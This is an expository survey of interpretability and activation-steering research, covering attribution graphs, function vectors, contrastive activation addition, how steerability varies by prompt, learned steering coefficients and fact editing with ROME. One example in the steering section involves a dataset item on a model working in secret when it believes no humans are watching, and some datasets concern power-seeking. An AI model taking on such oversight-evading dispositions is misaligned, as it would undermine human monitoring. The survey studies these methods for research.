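In a feed-forward block whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, each unit is either on or off on a given prompt. Holding that pattern fixed makes the block linear too. A decomposition that Byung-Doh Oh presented at Clippers, an Ohio State University discussion group, splits the final activation into contributions from each input token. It is exact when the activation function is piecewise linear, as it is here. Subtracting a token's contribution and recomputing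 the probabilities estimates that token's influence with only one run of the model. By this measure, language models rely mostly on words that tend to occur together, and less on grammatical links or on phrases that refer to the same thing.

The decomposition is exact for the run that took place, but subtracting a word's contribution is not the same as deleting the word, because deleting it would also have changed the attention weights.

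In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to feed-forward blocks with smooth activation functions. They trained a substitute for these blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are mostly inactive. Each unit, or feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or sport.

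For each prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors and add a constant correction wherever the substitute gets the original activation wrong. The resulting model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The input to a feature $t$ is then a sum,

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $f_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up the frozen paths between them. (Token embeddings and the corrections contribute further terms.) An attribution graph draws each term as an arrow. After "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one set of arrows runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball. Both raise the logit of "basketball".

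### What freezing leaves out

A frozen calculation doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, because it fixes the output of a head's QK unit (where to attend) while keeping its OV unit (what information moves). *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms for the two parts of a head.

An attribution graph can leave out the most interesting part of the explanation, which is why the model attended to a particular word. One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples mentions Aunt Sally, then ends a later sentence with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answers B because of features at option B, but not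 how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

The omission can make a prediction of an edit's effect wrong, not just incomplete. In the invented "actress" example, a frozen calculation would predict an effect with the wrong sign.

To test how well attribution graphs predict the effects of real interventions, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect (1 would mean a perfect ordering). Because the comparison uses absolute values, it measures how well the graphs rank effects by size, but not whether they predict the signs correctly.

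A second test compared how whole activations shifted in the simplified and original models. One layer after a change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew quickly in later layers, where the simplified model predicted the size of the shift much less accurately than its direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. They held attention fixed in the original model during these tests, so the figures probably overstate how well a graph would predict an ordinary edit.

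Their addition example shows that a graph can separate a model's pathways correctly, and so predict which digit an intervention will change, without being precise enough to predict the new digit. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which kept the tens digit and replaced the last digit with that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

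Ameisen and colleagues call such a graph only locally valid. The direct weights between features through the residual stream are the same for every prompt, but connections through attention vary with the attention weights. Even the fixed weights are hard to use, because many of the largest connect features that are never active together on real text.

A follow-up from Anthropic, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), adds the missing attention to the graphs by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features. This is possible because an attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one at each position. This helps explain why the model attended to "Sally". But the scores still go through a softmax, so contributions to the attention weights don't simply add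 up.

### Does steering recreate the model's own state?

An intervention can make the model answer correctly on every prompt tested and still work differently from the model's own computation. Shih and colleagues tested this for function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads while the model performs a task.

Each prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a question. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. The researchers also made shuffled prompts with the same inputs and outputs wrongly paired, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding the steering vector at the last token of a shuffled prompt pushed the model back towards the right answer.

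If the vector does this by recreating the activation from the correct prompt, then copying in the real activation at the same layer should also work, and so should a smaller steering vector scaled to the natural difference between the two runs. The table shows each intervention's effect on the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, averaged over 64 new prompts per model. Effects are percentages of the effect of copying in the last token's activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one.

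| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Another task's steering vector, full strength | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, full strength | 18% | −32% |

Neither prediction held. The full-strength vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, and shrinking them to natural size removed nearly all of their effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, so the right vector's success there is weak evidence about what its direction represents. Of the vectors tested in Llama, only the right one worked.

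The researchers also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network, from about layer 18 in Llama and 22 in Qwen. The models had evidently not turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task before those layers.

Shih and colleagues propose that stronger claims about an edit need stronger tests:

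| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit acts directly on the output | Apply it at the very end of the network |
| Later computation responds to the edit | Apply it earlier and see whether behaviour changes |
| The edit changes a state the model computes from | Also vary the next operation and check that the result follows from the edited state |

Their edits to a written state in the sequence-tracking task pass the last test, since the model applied the next move to the altered state, whichever move it was. They then tried a function vector on one version of that task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. The two interventions would look similar if judged by the answers alone, but only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the direct edit used.

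The negative result on ordinary steering rules out only the simple explanation that steering recreates the natural activation at the last token in the layer tested. The researchers chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, and they replaced only the last token's activation. At layer 7 or 8, attention may not yet have brought much information about the task to that position, and later layers could still read the shuffled examples. The model may well have a representation of the task that is spread over several positions or forms in later layers.

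### Reading a decision and changing it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid in which it must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted this reasoning and forced a choice between left, right, up and down to see which move the model would make at that point.

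They then looked at the activations for the last 12 or so reasoning tokens before the interruption. A trained readout could predict from these how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (the length of the reasoning alone gave 0.64). Controlling the choice was much harder:

| Edit to the reasoning window | Any change of move | Intended move |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector associated with a move | – | 3.6% |
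| Add a random vector of the same length | – | 3.6% |
| Swap in a low-dimensional part from another run | – | 0% |
| Swap in the whole window from another run | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Skip one attention or feed-forward block | up to 29.2% | no target |

The targeted vector did no better than a random one, so there is no sign that its direction mattered. The full swap changed the move in 25.0% of pairs. That alone is not evidence of transfer, since skipping a block could disrupt the choice at least as often. If the swap had only disrupted the choice, and the three other moves were equally likely, about 8% of pairs would have switched to the intended move. In fact, 20.8% did, so the swap probably transferred something about the other run's choice. However, that figure comes from the best layer tested, and the model does not favour all moves equally.

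The experiment doesn't show that the model ignores the information in these activations. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no steering vector known to work on this model to check their method against. The readout also predicted how settled the model's choice was, while the edits were meant to change which move it preferred. Being able to read the first from an activation doesn't guarantee that editing the activation can control the second.

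Editing the text worked far better than the window swap. Adding a sentence that said the model's second choice was correct switched the preference in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Editing the text probably worked better because new text enters at the first layer and can affect everything after it. A window swap at one layer leaves the rest of the reasoning in place, and the median trace was 1,480 tokens long, so the original decision is still available to later layers from the other tokens.

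### Findings that carry over to other prompts

Some causal results hold beyond a single prompt. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are". They used 400 pairs of sentence openings, like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", to look for a circuit, a set of components responsible for the behaviour. They found that 18 of about 131,000 feed-forward units and one of 128 attention heads carry most of the signal.

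Sufficiency here is the share of the difference in output between the two sentences that patching transfers. Suppose the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are" is +3 for the singular sentence and −3 for the plural one, a difference of 6. If patching in the plural activations moves the singular sentence's value from +3 to −1.5, a change of 4.5, sufficiency is 4.5/6, or 75%.

The circuit also worked in sentences with relative clauses, in simple sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and in examples from Wikipedia. But this result applies to the finished model; earlier in training, Pythia-1B used two different heads for the same job, with similar accuracy.

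*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports transfer between prompts with different numbers of examples. The model had to continue patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. Patching attention-head outputs from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB, with 200 prompts for each pattern. The two prompts shared their last example, which makes transfer easier than between unrelated prompts.

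Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on a single task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence types fell into two groups: circuits within a group had much in common, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They conclude that one can't reliably predict what steering a task's circuit will do on an unfamiliar type of sentence. They also tried sparse training, which tends to produce more compact circuits, but found no strong evidence that it solves the problem.

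Low overlap between circuits is, on its own, weaker evidence than it looks, because methods for finding circuits are unstable. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes cases where a circuit found on a question did not reproduce the model's performance on that question, but circuits found on paraphrases did. Small differences in the scores can change which connections a method selects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the result depends on how researchers divide up the network and measure success.

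A more informative test is to find components on one kind of prompt and intervene on them in another, as Yao and colleagues did. Their result is good evidence that Pythia-1B relies on much the same components for agreement across many sentences. But their sufficiency score compares averages over all the sentence pairs, so a circuit with a high score could still have little effect, or the opposite effect, on some pairs.

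## How much one steering vector's effect varies between prompts

Steering vectors make it easy to measure how much an intervention's effect depends on the text. Researchers add the same vector at the same layer after every prompt, so any difference in the effect comes from the prompt. Most of the large measurements use contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023.

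### Contrastive activation addition and steerability

The method starts from multiple-choice questions about a behaviour. One question asks whether the model would say that it can reach its goals better by working in secret, with the options "(A) No" and "(B) Yes". The behaviour here is believing that no humans are watching, so B is the matching answer. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with "A" appended and once with "B", and records the activation at the answer letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over $n$ questions:

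$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\right],$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^+$ the matching answer and $y_i^-$ the other one. Subtracting removes what the two runs have in common, such as the topic of the question. The matching answer is A in about half the questions and B in the rest, so that the vector doesn't simply encode a letter.

To steer, the researcher adds $\lambda v$ to the activation at the last token of a new question, in the same layer, and measures the gap between the logits of the two answers:

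$$m(\lambda) = z_{y^+} - z_{y^-} .$$

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this gap at seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope steerability. A slope of 0.8 means that raising $\lambda$ by one shifts the gap by about 0.8 towards the matching answer. A prompt with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that adding the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

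Fitting the line to the average gap over a whole dataset gives a slope equal to the average of the individual prompts' slopes. In an invented example where 60% of prompts have a slope of +1 and 40% have a slope of −0.5, the dataset's slope is +0.4, even though the vector moves the second group the wrong way.

### Forty behaviours in two models

Tan and colleagues were the first to report how much steerability varies from prompt to prompt. They used 40 datasets, most of them made up of questions a language model had written about a persona, an opinion or a risky inclination such as seeking power. They steered Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21, the layers where steering worked best on validation questions.

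Every behaviour had some prompts with negative steerability, and in several datasets nearly half the prompts did. Behaviours that steered well overall, such as agreeing to a neutral change of goals, had slopes spread widely around a single peak. Those that steered badly often had two clusters of prompts, as in a dataset on preferring short-term rewards, and sometimes one of the clusters was below zero.

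Two clusters suggest that some feature of the prompts divides them into groups. Tan and colleagues found two candidates: whether the matching answer is A or B and, in datasets with yes-or-no answers, whether it is "Yes" or "No". Steering towards "Yes" was easier in most datasets. The favoured letter varied between datasets. The vector for accepting neutral goals worked better when the matching answer was B, while one for self-awareness worked better when it was A.

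Here the slope depends on the letter, unlike in the familiar bias where a model favours answering "A". A constant preference for "A" adds the same amount to the gap at every $\lambda$, so it doesn't change the slope. Correcting the model's outputs for a favourite letter therefore wouldn't help. Balancing the training questions hadn't prevented the problem either, which makes sense if it comes less from the vector than from how later layers respond to it, since those layers also process the options in the prompt.

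Letter and wording account for much of the variation in some datasets but leave most of it unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues also checked whether they had steered the worst datasets at the wrong layer, but the same layers worked best. Changing the range of $\lambda$ made little difference.

They then changed the prompts by adding an instruction, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" for the example above, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a chat model reads first) or before the user's question. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well with the original prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. These correlations compare whole datasets, so they don't show whether an individual question keeps its slope when the instructions change.

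Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but it is a problem for steering because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

### Seven ways to write the training prompts

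In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better training set would give a more reliable vector. They used 36 datasets from the same collection and only one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. They made seven types of training prompt by using one, two or all three of these ingredients: an appended answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They computed each vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 others at $\lambda = 1$. They counted a question as anti-steerable if steering lowered the gap at all, which is a simpler test than a fitted slope.

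All seven prompt types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But steering moved 29% to 43% of the samples in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt type. The share for individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half the samples moved in the wrong direction, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

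More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. With 200 to 500 training questions, a fresh sample gave almost exactly the same vector (a cosine above 0.99). Changing the type of prompt could change the vector much more, with cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranging from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. So quite different vectors gave similar average results and a similar share of failures.

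### Predicting which behaviours will steer well

Braun and colleagues found a way to tell, before steering, which datasets are likely to give effective steering vectors. Each training question gives its own difference vector, and the test is how closely these vectors align with their average. The average represents them poorly if they point in many different directions. If most of them point close to it, the steering vector tends to have a larger effect and fewer anti-steerable samples.

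A second predictor is how cleanly the activations for matching and non-matching answers separate along the steering vector. With $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the two means along that line, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ for the variances, the researchers use

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}} .$$

If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, then $d'$ is 4 and the two groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. In the thesis that grew out of this work, Braun concludes that a single straight direction is often too crude a model of how the network represents a behaviour. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't test it against a nonlinear alternative.

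All of this came from one 2023 model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the exercise on six newer ones: two sizes each of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used 38 datasets, of which 26 concern personas, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. Their main measure is a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^-},$$

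where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of the steering vector and the two traces are the total variances of the activations for matching and non-matching answers. They also measured the alignment of the individual differences with $v$, much as Braun and colleagues had. Two further measures describe the shape of the activations: manifold capacity, which is higher when the two groups stay separable in fewer random dimensions, and intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions over which the difference vectors really spread.

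Every combination of a dataset and a layer counts as one data point. The table gives the correlation of each measure with steerability.

| Measure | Range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

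The controls matter because some layers steer better than others for nearly every behaviour, and some behaviours steer better at nearly every layer. Either pattern alone could create a correlation. The signal-to-noise ratio still has a rank correlation of 0.72 after layer differences are removed and 0.56 after dataset differences are removed, so it seems better at ranking behaviours than at ranking layers for one behaviour.

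The length of $v$ may explain part of the correlation, because it is in the numerator of the ratio and also sets the size of the added vector $\lambda v$ for a given $\lambda$. But the alignment measure, which ignores length, does nearly as well. On the persona datasets, the full ratio also did better than its numerator alone in most of the models.

Separation may predict steering because a high signal-to-noise ratio is a sign that averaging has found the right direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations by mixing a known direction for the behaviour with many others. The ratio tracked how closely the estimated vector matched the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and had little to do with how crowded the space was. This explanation applies to a real model only if the model has one direction for the behaviour, as the artificial data assumes.

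A vector can also represent a concept correctly and still have no effect at the chosen layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 families of concepts using linear accessibility, a score that is high when a concept at some layer already aligns with the model's output vocabulary. Steering had a stronger effect where the score was higher. Some concepts were present in earlier layers but not yet aligned with the output vocabulary, and steering them there had no effect.

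### Predicting the effect on one prompt

Accurately predicting how steerable a behaviour is on average doesn't tell us how a vector will affect a particular prompt. The steerability that Bhattarai and Alhanai predict is a slope fitted to average gaps. A dataset in which every prompt has a slope of +0.4 would get the same score as the invented one above, where the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on two prompts in five. Braun and colleagues' alignment measure also predicts the share of anti-steerable samples, but not which samples they are.

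The answer letter and the yes-or-no wording give some information about single prompts, but researchers disagree about how much more can be found. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that there is a limit. For any prompt, a line can be drawn from the model's current representation to one that would express the target concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many examples will rarely point exactly along that line, so part of it will be perpendicular to the line. That part contains some of other concepts, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions and a language model must represent many more concepts than that.

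According to Gao and colleagues, one can estimate from the line how large the sideways part is. One can't tell whether it will help or hinder, since different mixtures of concepts can produce the same line. The general trend is then visible while the outcome for a single prompt is not. Their experiments with 100 concepts fit this picture. But the argument is about what one can infer from the difference between two representations. It doesn't rule out a better forecast that uses the rest of the network, and running the steered model settles the matter anyway. (They also point to earlier work in which separation did not reliably match steering results. That sits uneasily with the strong correlations in the newer models, and differences in tasks and methods may be to blame.)

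The first few tokens of a steered answer are very useful for predicting whether the steering will work. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, using 150 concepts and 50 prompts. An automatic judge sorted the answers by whether the concept was missing, the answer worked, or the steering was so strong that the answer no longer made sense. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict this result from the first few tokens by comparing the steered activations with those of the unsteered model reading the same tokens.

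For vectors made by subtracting averages, the classifier reached an F1 score, averaged over the three groups, of about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. Missed cases and false alarms both lower this score, and 1 is perfect. The classifier can help find a good steering strength without generating thousands of complete answers. But it needs the start of a steered run, so the effect still can't be computed without running the steered model.

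The same data show that a slope is a poor summary for free text, because the share of successful answers rises with strength and then falls as more answers become incoherent. Success rates over the strengths tested were only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the method. The range of strengths that worked varied sharply between concepts and less between prompts, so the prompt isn't always the largest source of variation.

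Increasing the steering strength does not solve the problem of prompts that respond weakly. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of its prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. At $\lambda = 8$ the vector nearly always shifted the logits, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. The paper also measured how often vectors moved answers in the right direction on seven datasets. The best vector for each dataset did so 66% to 77% of the time, and for six of the seven, that vector was built from a different dataset. In two of those six cases, the cosine similarity between the two datasets was negative. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each vector represents the behaviour it is named after.

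### Building the vector from other activations

Contrastive activation addition reads the activation at the answer letter, when the answer is already written, which may be too late. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only the activations used to build the vector and kept the rest of the steering procedure fixed. They tried to make Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B mention particular things such as cats or coffee, adopt a style, refuse requests, or give readable nonsense. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the target and was still normal text.

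Steering succeeded 48% of the time on average with vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before any answer. It succeeded 25% of the time with vectors from the last token of a prompt plus a finished answer, and 20% with vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer without its prompt. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations come from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour.

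Tasks with short answers allow a cleaner test. In an antonym task, the model must work out "small" from "big" before it writes the answer, but no longer needs to afterwards. Vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included it. This also helps explain why answers sometimes make good training data for styles, since a model halfway through an emoji-filled reply is still preparing to write more emojis.

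The activation just before an answer contains plenty that has nothing to do with the target. One of the prompts first instructs the model to talk about dogs, shows examples, and then ends with an unfinished sentence about feeling less stressed "with my". Ye and colleagues run the model on this ending a second time without the instruction and examples, and subtract:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{full prompt}} - h_{\text{ending only}} .$$

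What's left should be mostly the preparation to say "dog". Averaging these differences raised success rates well above those of ordinary contrasts between positive and negative examples:

| Model | Positive examples only | Minus negative examples | Minus the ending alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

These gains are large, but the scores are inflated for every method because the researchers report the best result over many layers and strengths. Reading activations before the answer still worked better than averaging them across the answer when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

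Braun and colleagues, however, saw no clear benefit from their own prompt types that stop before the answer. Both results may be right, because Braun and colleagues steered a choice between two letters with one layer and one strength, while Ye and colleagues steered free text with a wide search. A higher success rate is still only an improvement on average. The best vector for Gemma failed on about one answer in seven, and the method doesn't identify those answers beforehand.

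### Setting the strength from the prompt

Instead of looking for a better vector, one can let its strength depend on the text. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed direction $d$ of length one in each layer and compute the coefficient from the current activation:

$$h' = h + (w\cdot h + b)\,d .$$

Each layer has its own learned vector $w$ and number $b$. With $w = 0$, the method is ordinary steering at strength $b$. With $w = -d$ and $b = 0$, it removes the activation's component along $d$, which is the directional ablation described earlier. The method can learn to add a direction, remove it, or do something in between. The coefficient can be positive for one token and negative for another. In one demonstration, the method made one field of a structured answer more cheerful and another gloomier, which no single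 strength could do.

The researchers first find $d$ from prompts, usually 200, labelled by whether they contain a concept. Then they freeze the model and learn $w$ and $b$ from only ten pairs of a prompt and a desired completion, by making each token of the completion more likely. On Qwen2.5-7B this took under three minutes, while searching for a fixed strength by generating and grading answers took about an hour.

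The tests covered 11 tasks, including reasoning step by step, translating, refusing toxic requests and writing in a pompous style, with 50 new prompts per task. The table shows average accuracy. The detector column shows results for *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, which multiplies a fixed strength by the output of a detector for the concept.

| Model | Fixed strength | Strength set by a detector | Learned coefficient | Learned coefficient, random direction |
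|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 67.7 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 76.6 | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 | 46.5 |

The gains vary by task. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose by 35 points for avoiding repetition, 34 for step-by-step reasoning and 22 for translation. It barely changed for positive sentiment or refusing toxic requests, and it fell by 5 points for pompous style. One steering strength apparently suits most prompts for simple changes of tone.

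It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from adapting to the prompt. The fixed method in the table uses one strength for all layers, which the researchers choose by trial and error. The new method learns different values for every layer and uses a different training objective, so it has several advantages at once. The detector-based method also adapts to the prompt, but it gains very little.

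The last column has the strangest results. Random directions scored only 23% to 36% at a fixed strength but did far better with a learned coefficient. In Qwen, a random direction with a learned coefficient even beat the proper direction at a fixed strength. The learned coefficient evidently accounts for much of the effect, so success here is poor evidence that a direction represents what it is labeled as representing. Similarly, Shih and colleagues found that another task's vector steered Qwen just as well as the right one.

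A learned coefficient could in principle make a vector work on anti-steerable prompts. Suppose the response is linear, and a vector has a slope of +1 on one prompt and −0.5 on another. A fixed strength of 2 changes the gaps by +2 and −1. Learned coefficients of 2 and −1 would change them by +2 and +0.5, so both would move in the right direction. But if the method wrongly sets the second coefficient to 3, that prompt's gap changes by −1.5, which is worse than with the fixed strength. Nothing in the training rules this out. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, the method learns about 131,000 numbers from ten examples, so one has to test how it behaves on unfamiliar text.

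The effect can't be computed from the unedited run either. With a fixed vector, the editor knows in advance what will be added at each layer. With activation-dependent coefficients, the first addition changes the activation that reaches the second layer, which changes the second coefficient, and so on. The unedited run therefore gives only the first coefficient. Finding the later ones, like finding the effect on the logits, requires running the edited model.

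Hsu and colleagues report accuracy, not the share of prompts where the output moves the wrong way, and they didn't aim to guarantee anything about single prompts. Higher accuracy on new prompts means that more of them produce the desired output, which is what most users care about. But it doesn't guarantee that the effect has the same sign on every prompt, or make the effect computable.

### Several behaviours at once

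Adding two steering vectors creates a further kind of context, because each one now acts on activations that the other has changed. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, extended the learned coefficients to this case. For behaviours $a = 1,\dots,n$, each layer applies

$$h' = h + \sum_{a=1}^{n}\left(w_a\cdot h + b_a\right)d_a .$$

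The researchers call each coefficient a gate. They first train the gates for single behaviours, with a penalty that keeps them near a strength known to work, because otherwise the gates tend to shrink towards having no effect. They then train the gates for a combination of behaviours together, on completions that show all the desired behaviours.

The study tested nine models on 126 pairs, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behavioural targets, such as answering humorously in Polish. The score is a harmonic mean of how well the answer meets each target and, for most behaviours, how relevant it is. A low rating pulls a harmonic mean down more than an ordinary average, so ratings of 90 and 30 give 45 instead of 60.

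| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed strengths, added together | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately, then combined | 64.8 |
| Asking for both in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one frozen | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

When used together, separately trained gates did worse than prompting, although the same gates used alone had beaten prompting in seven of the nine models. So one gate's effect isn't a fixed quantity that can be added to another's. After joint training, the gates in Llama 3.1 8B were more often strongly active at the same token, and the share of cases in which they had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. The directions hadn't changed, but each gate had learned to adjust for the other's activity.

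Jointly trained gates also did less damage to general knowledge and reasoning than fixed strengths did. On tests of these abilities, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates for two behaviours, and 41.6% with two fixed strengths. The gates also worked in languages they weren't trained on. This is good evidence that they are reliable on average over varied prompts, but anyone who adds a third behaviour has to train and test the combination again.

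### Whether the findings hold on newer models

The claim that some behaviours are much easier to steer than others holds up well across models. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between datasets' steerability in Llama 2 and in Qwen1.5, and the agreement remained high when they added Gemma 2 2B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Bhattarai and Alhanai also found the link between separation and steerability in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

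There is less evidence on individual prompts. The range of 29% to 43% comes from Llama 2-7B-Chat answering multiple-choice questions, and Bhattarai and Alhanai don't report a corresponding share for their newer models. Even between the two models that Tan and colleagues compared most closely, the amount of variation within a dataset correlated only moderately (rank correlation 0.47). The share for a current model could be much higher or lower.

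Newer models probably have some anti-steerable prompts, on which the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Fan and colleagues found that the range of workable strengths varied between prompts in Qwen3-1.7B, and newer models still use the attention, gated units and normalisation that make a fixed vector's effect depend on the text. But Fan and colleagues scored whole answers, not logit gaps, and an answer may lack the concept either because the vector had little effect or because it had the opposite effect. Finding the share of anti-steerable prompts would require repeating the per-prompt measurement on a newer model, preferably with free text as well as two-option questions.

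## Why an edited fact can fail when other text comes first

Fact editing aims to change one fact about one subject wherever that subject comes up, and to leave everything else alone, whereas a steering vector shifts the model's behaviour on every text. For example, an edit might make a model complete "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon" instead of "Apple". The two best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, do this by changing weights in feed-forward blocks. Both nearly always work when the prompt stands alone, but fail more often when other text comes before it.

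### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing. Their patching experiments on GPT-2 XL suggested that the model recalls a fact mainly in the feed-forward blocks of its middle layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME treats one such block as a lookup table. Let $k$ be the vector of unit outputs inside the block, and $W$ the matrix that turns it into the block's output. At "Cook", $k$ is the key, which stands for the subject, and $Wk$ is the value, which carries what the model has stored about him. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.)

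To insert a fact, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a new value $v_*$. It finds $v_*$ by gradient descent, looking for the block output at "Cook" that makes "Amazon" most likely, with a penalty for changing the predictions after "Tim Cook is a". It then looks for a new matrix $W'$ that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ and disturbs the existing pairs of keys and values as little as possible. The solution is

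$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ plays down the directions that many keys share, so the new fact interferes less with old ones.

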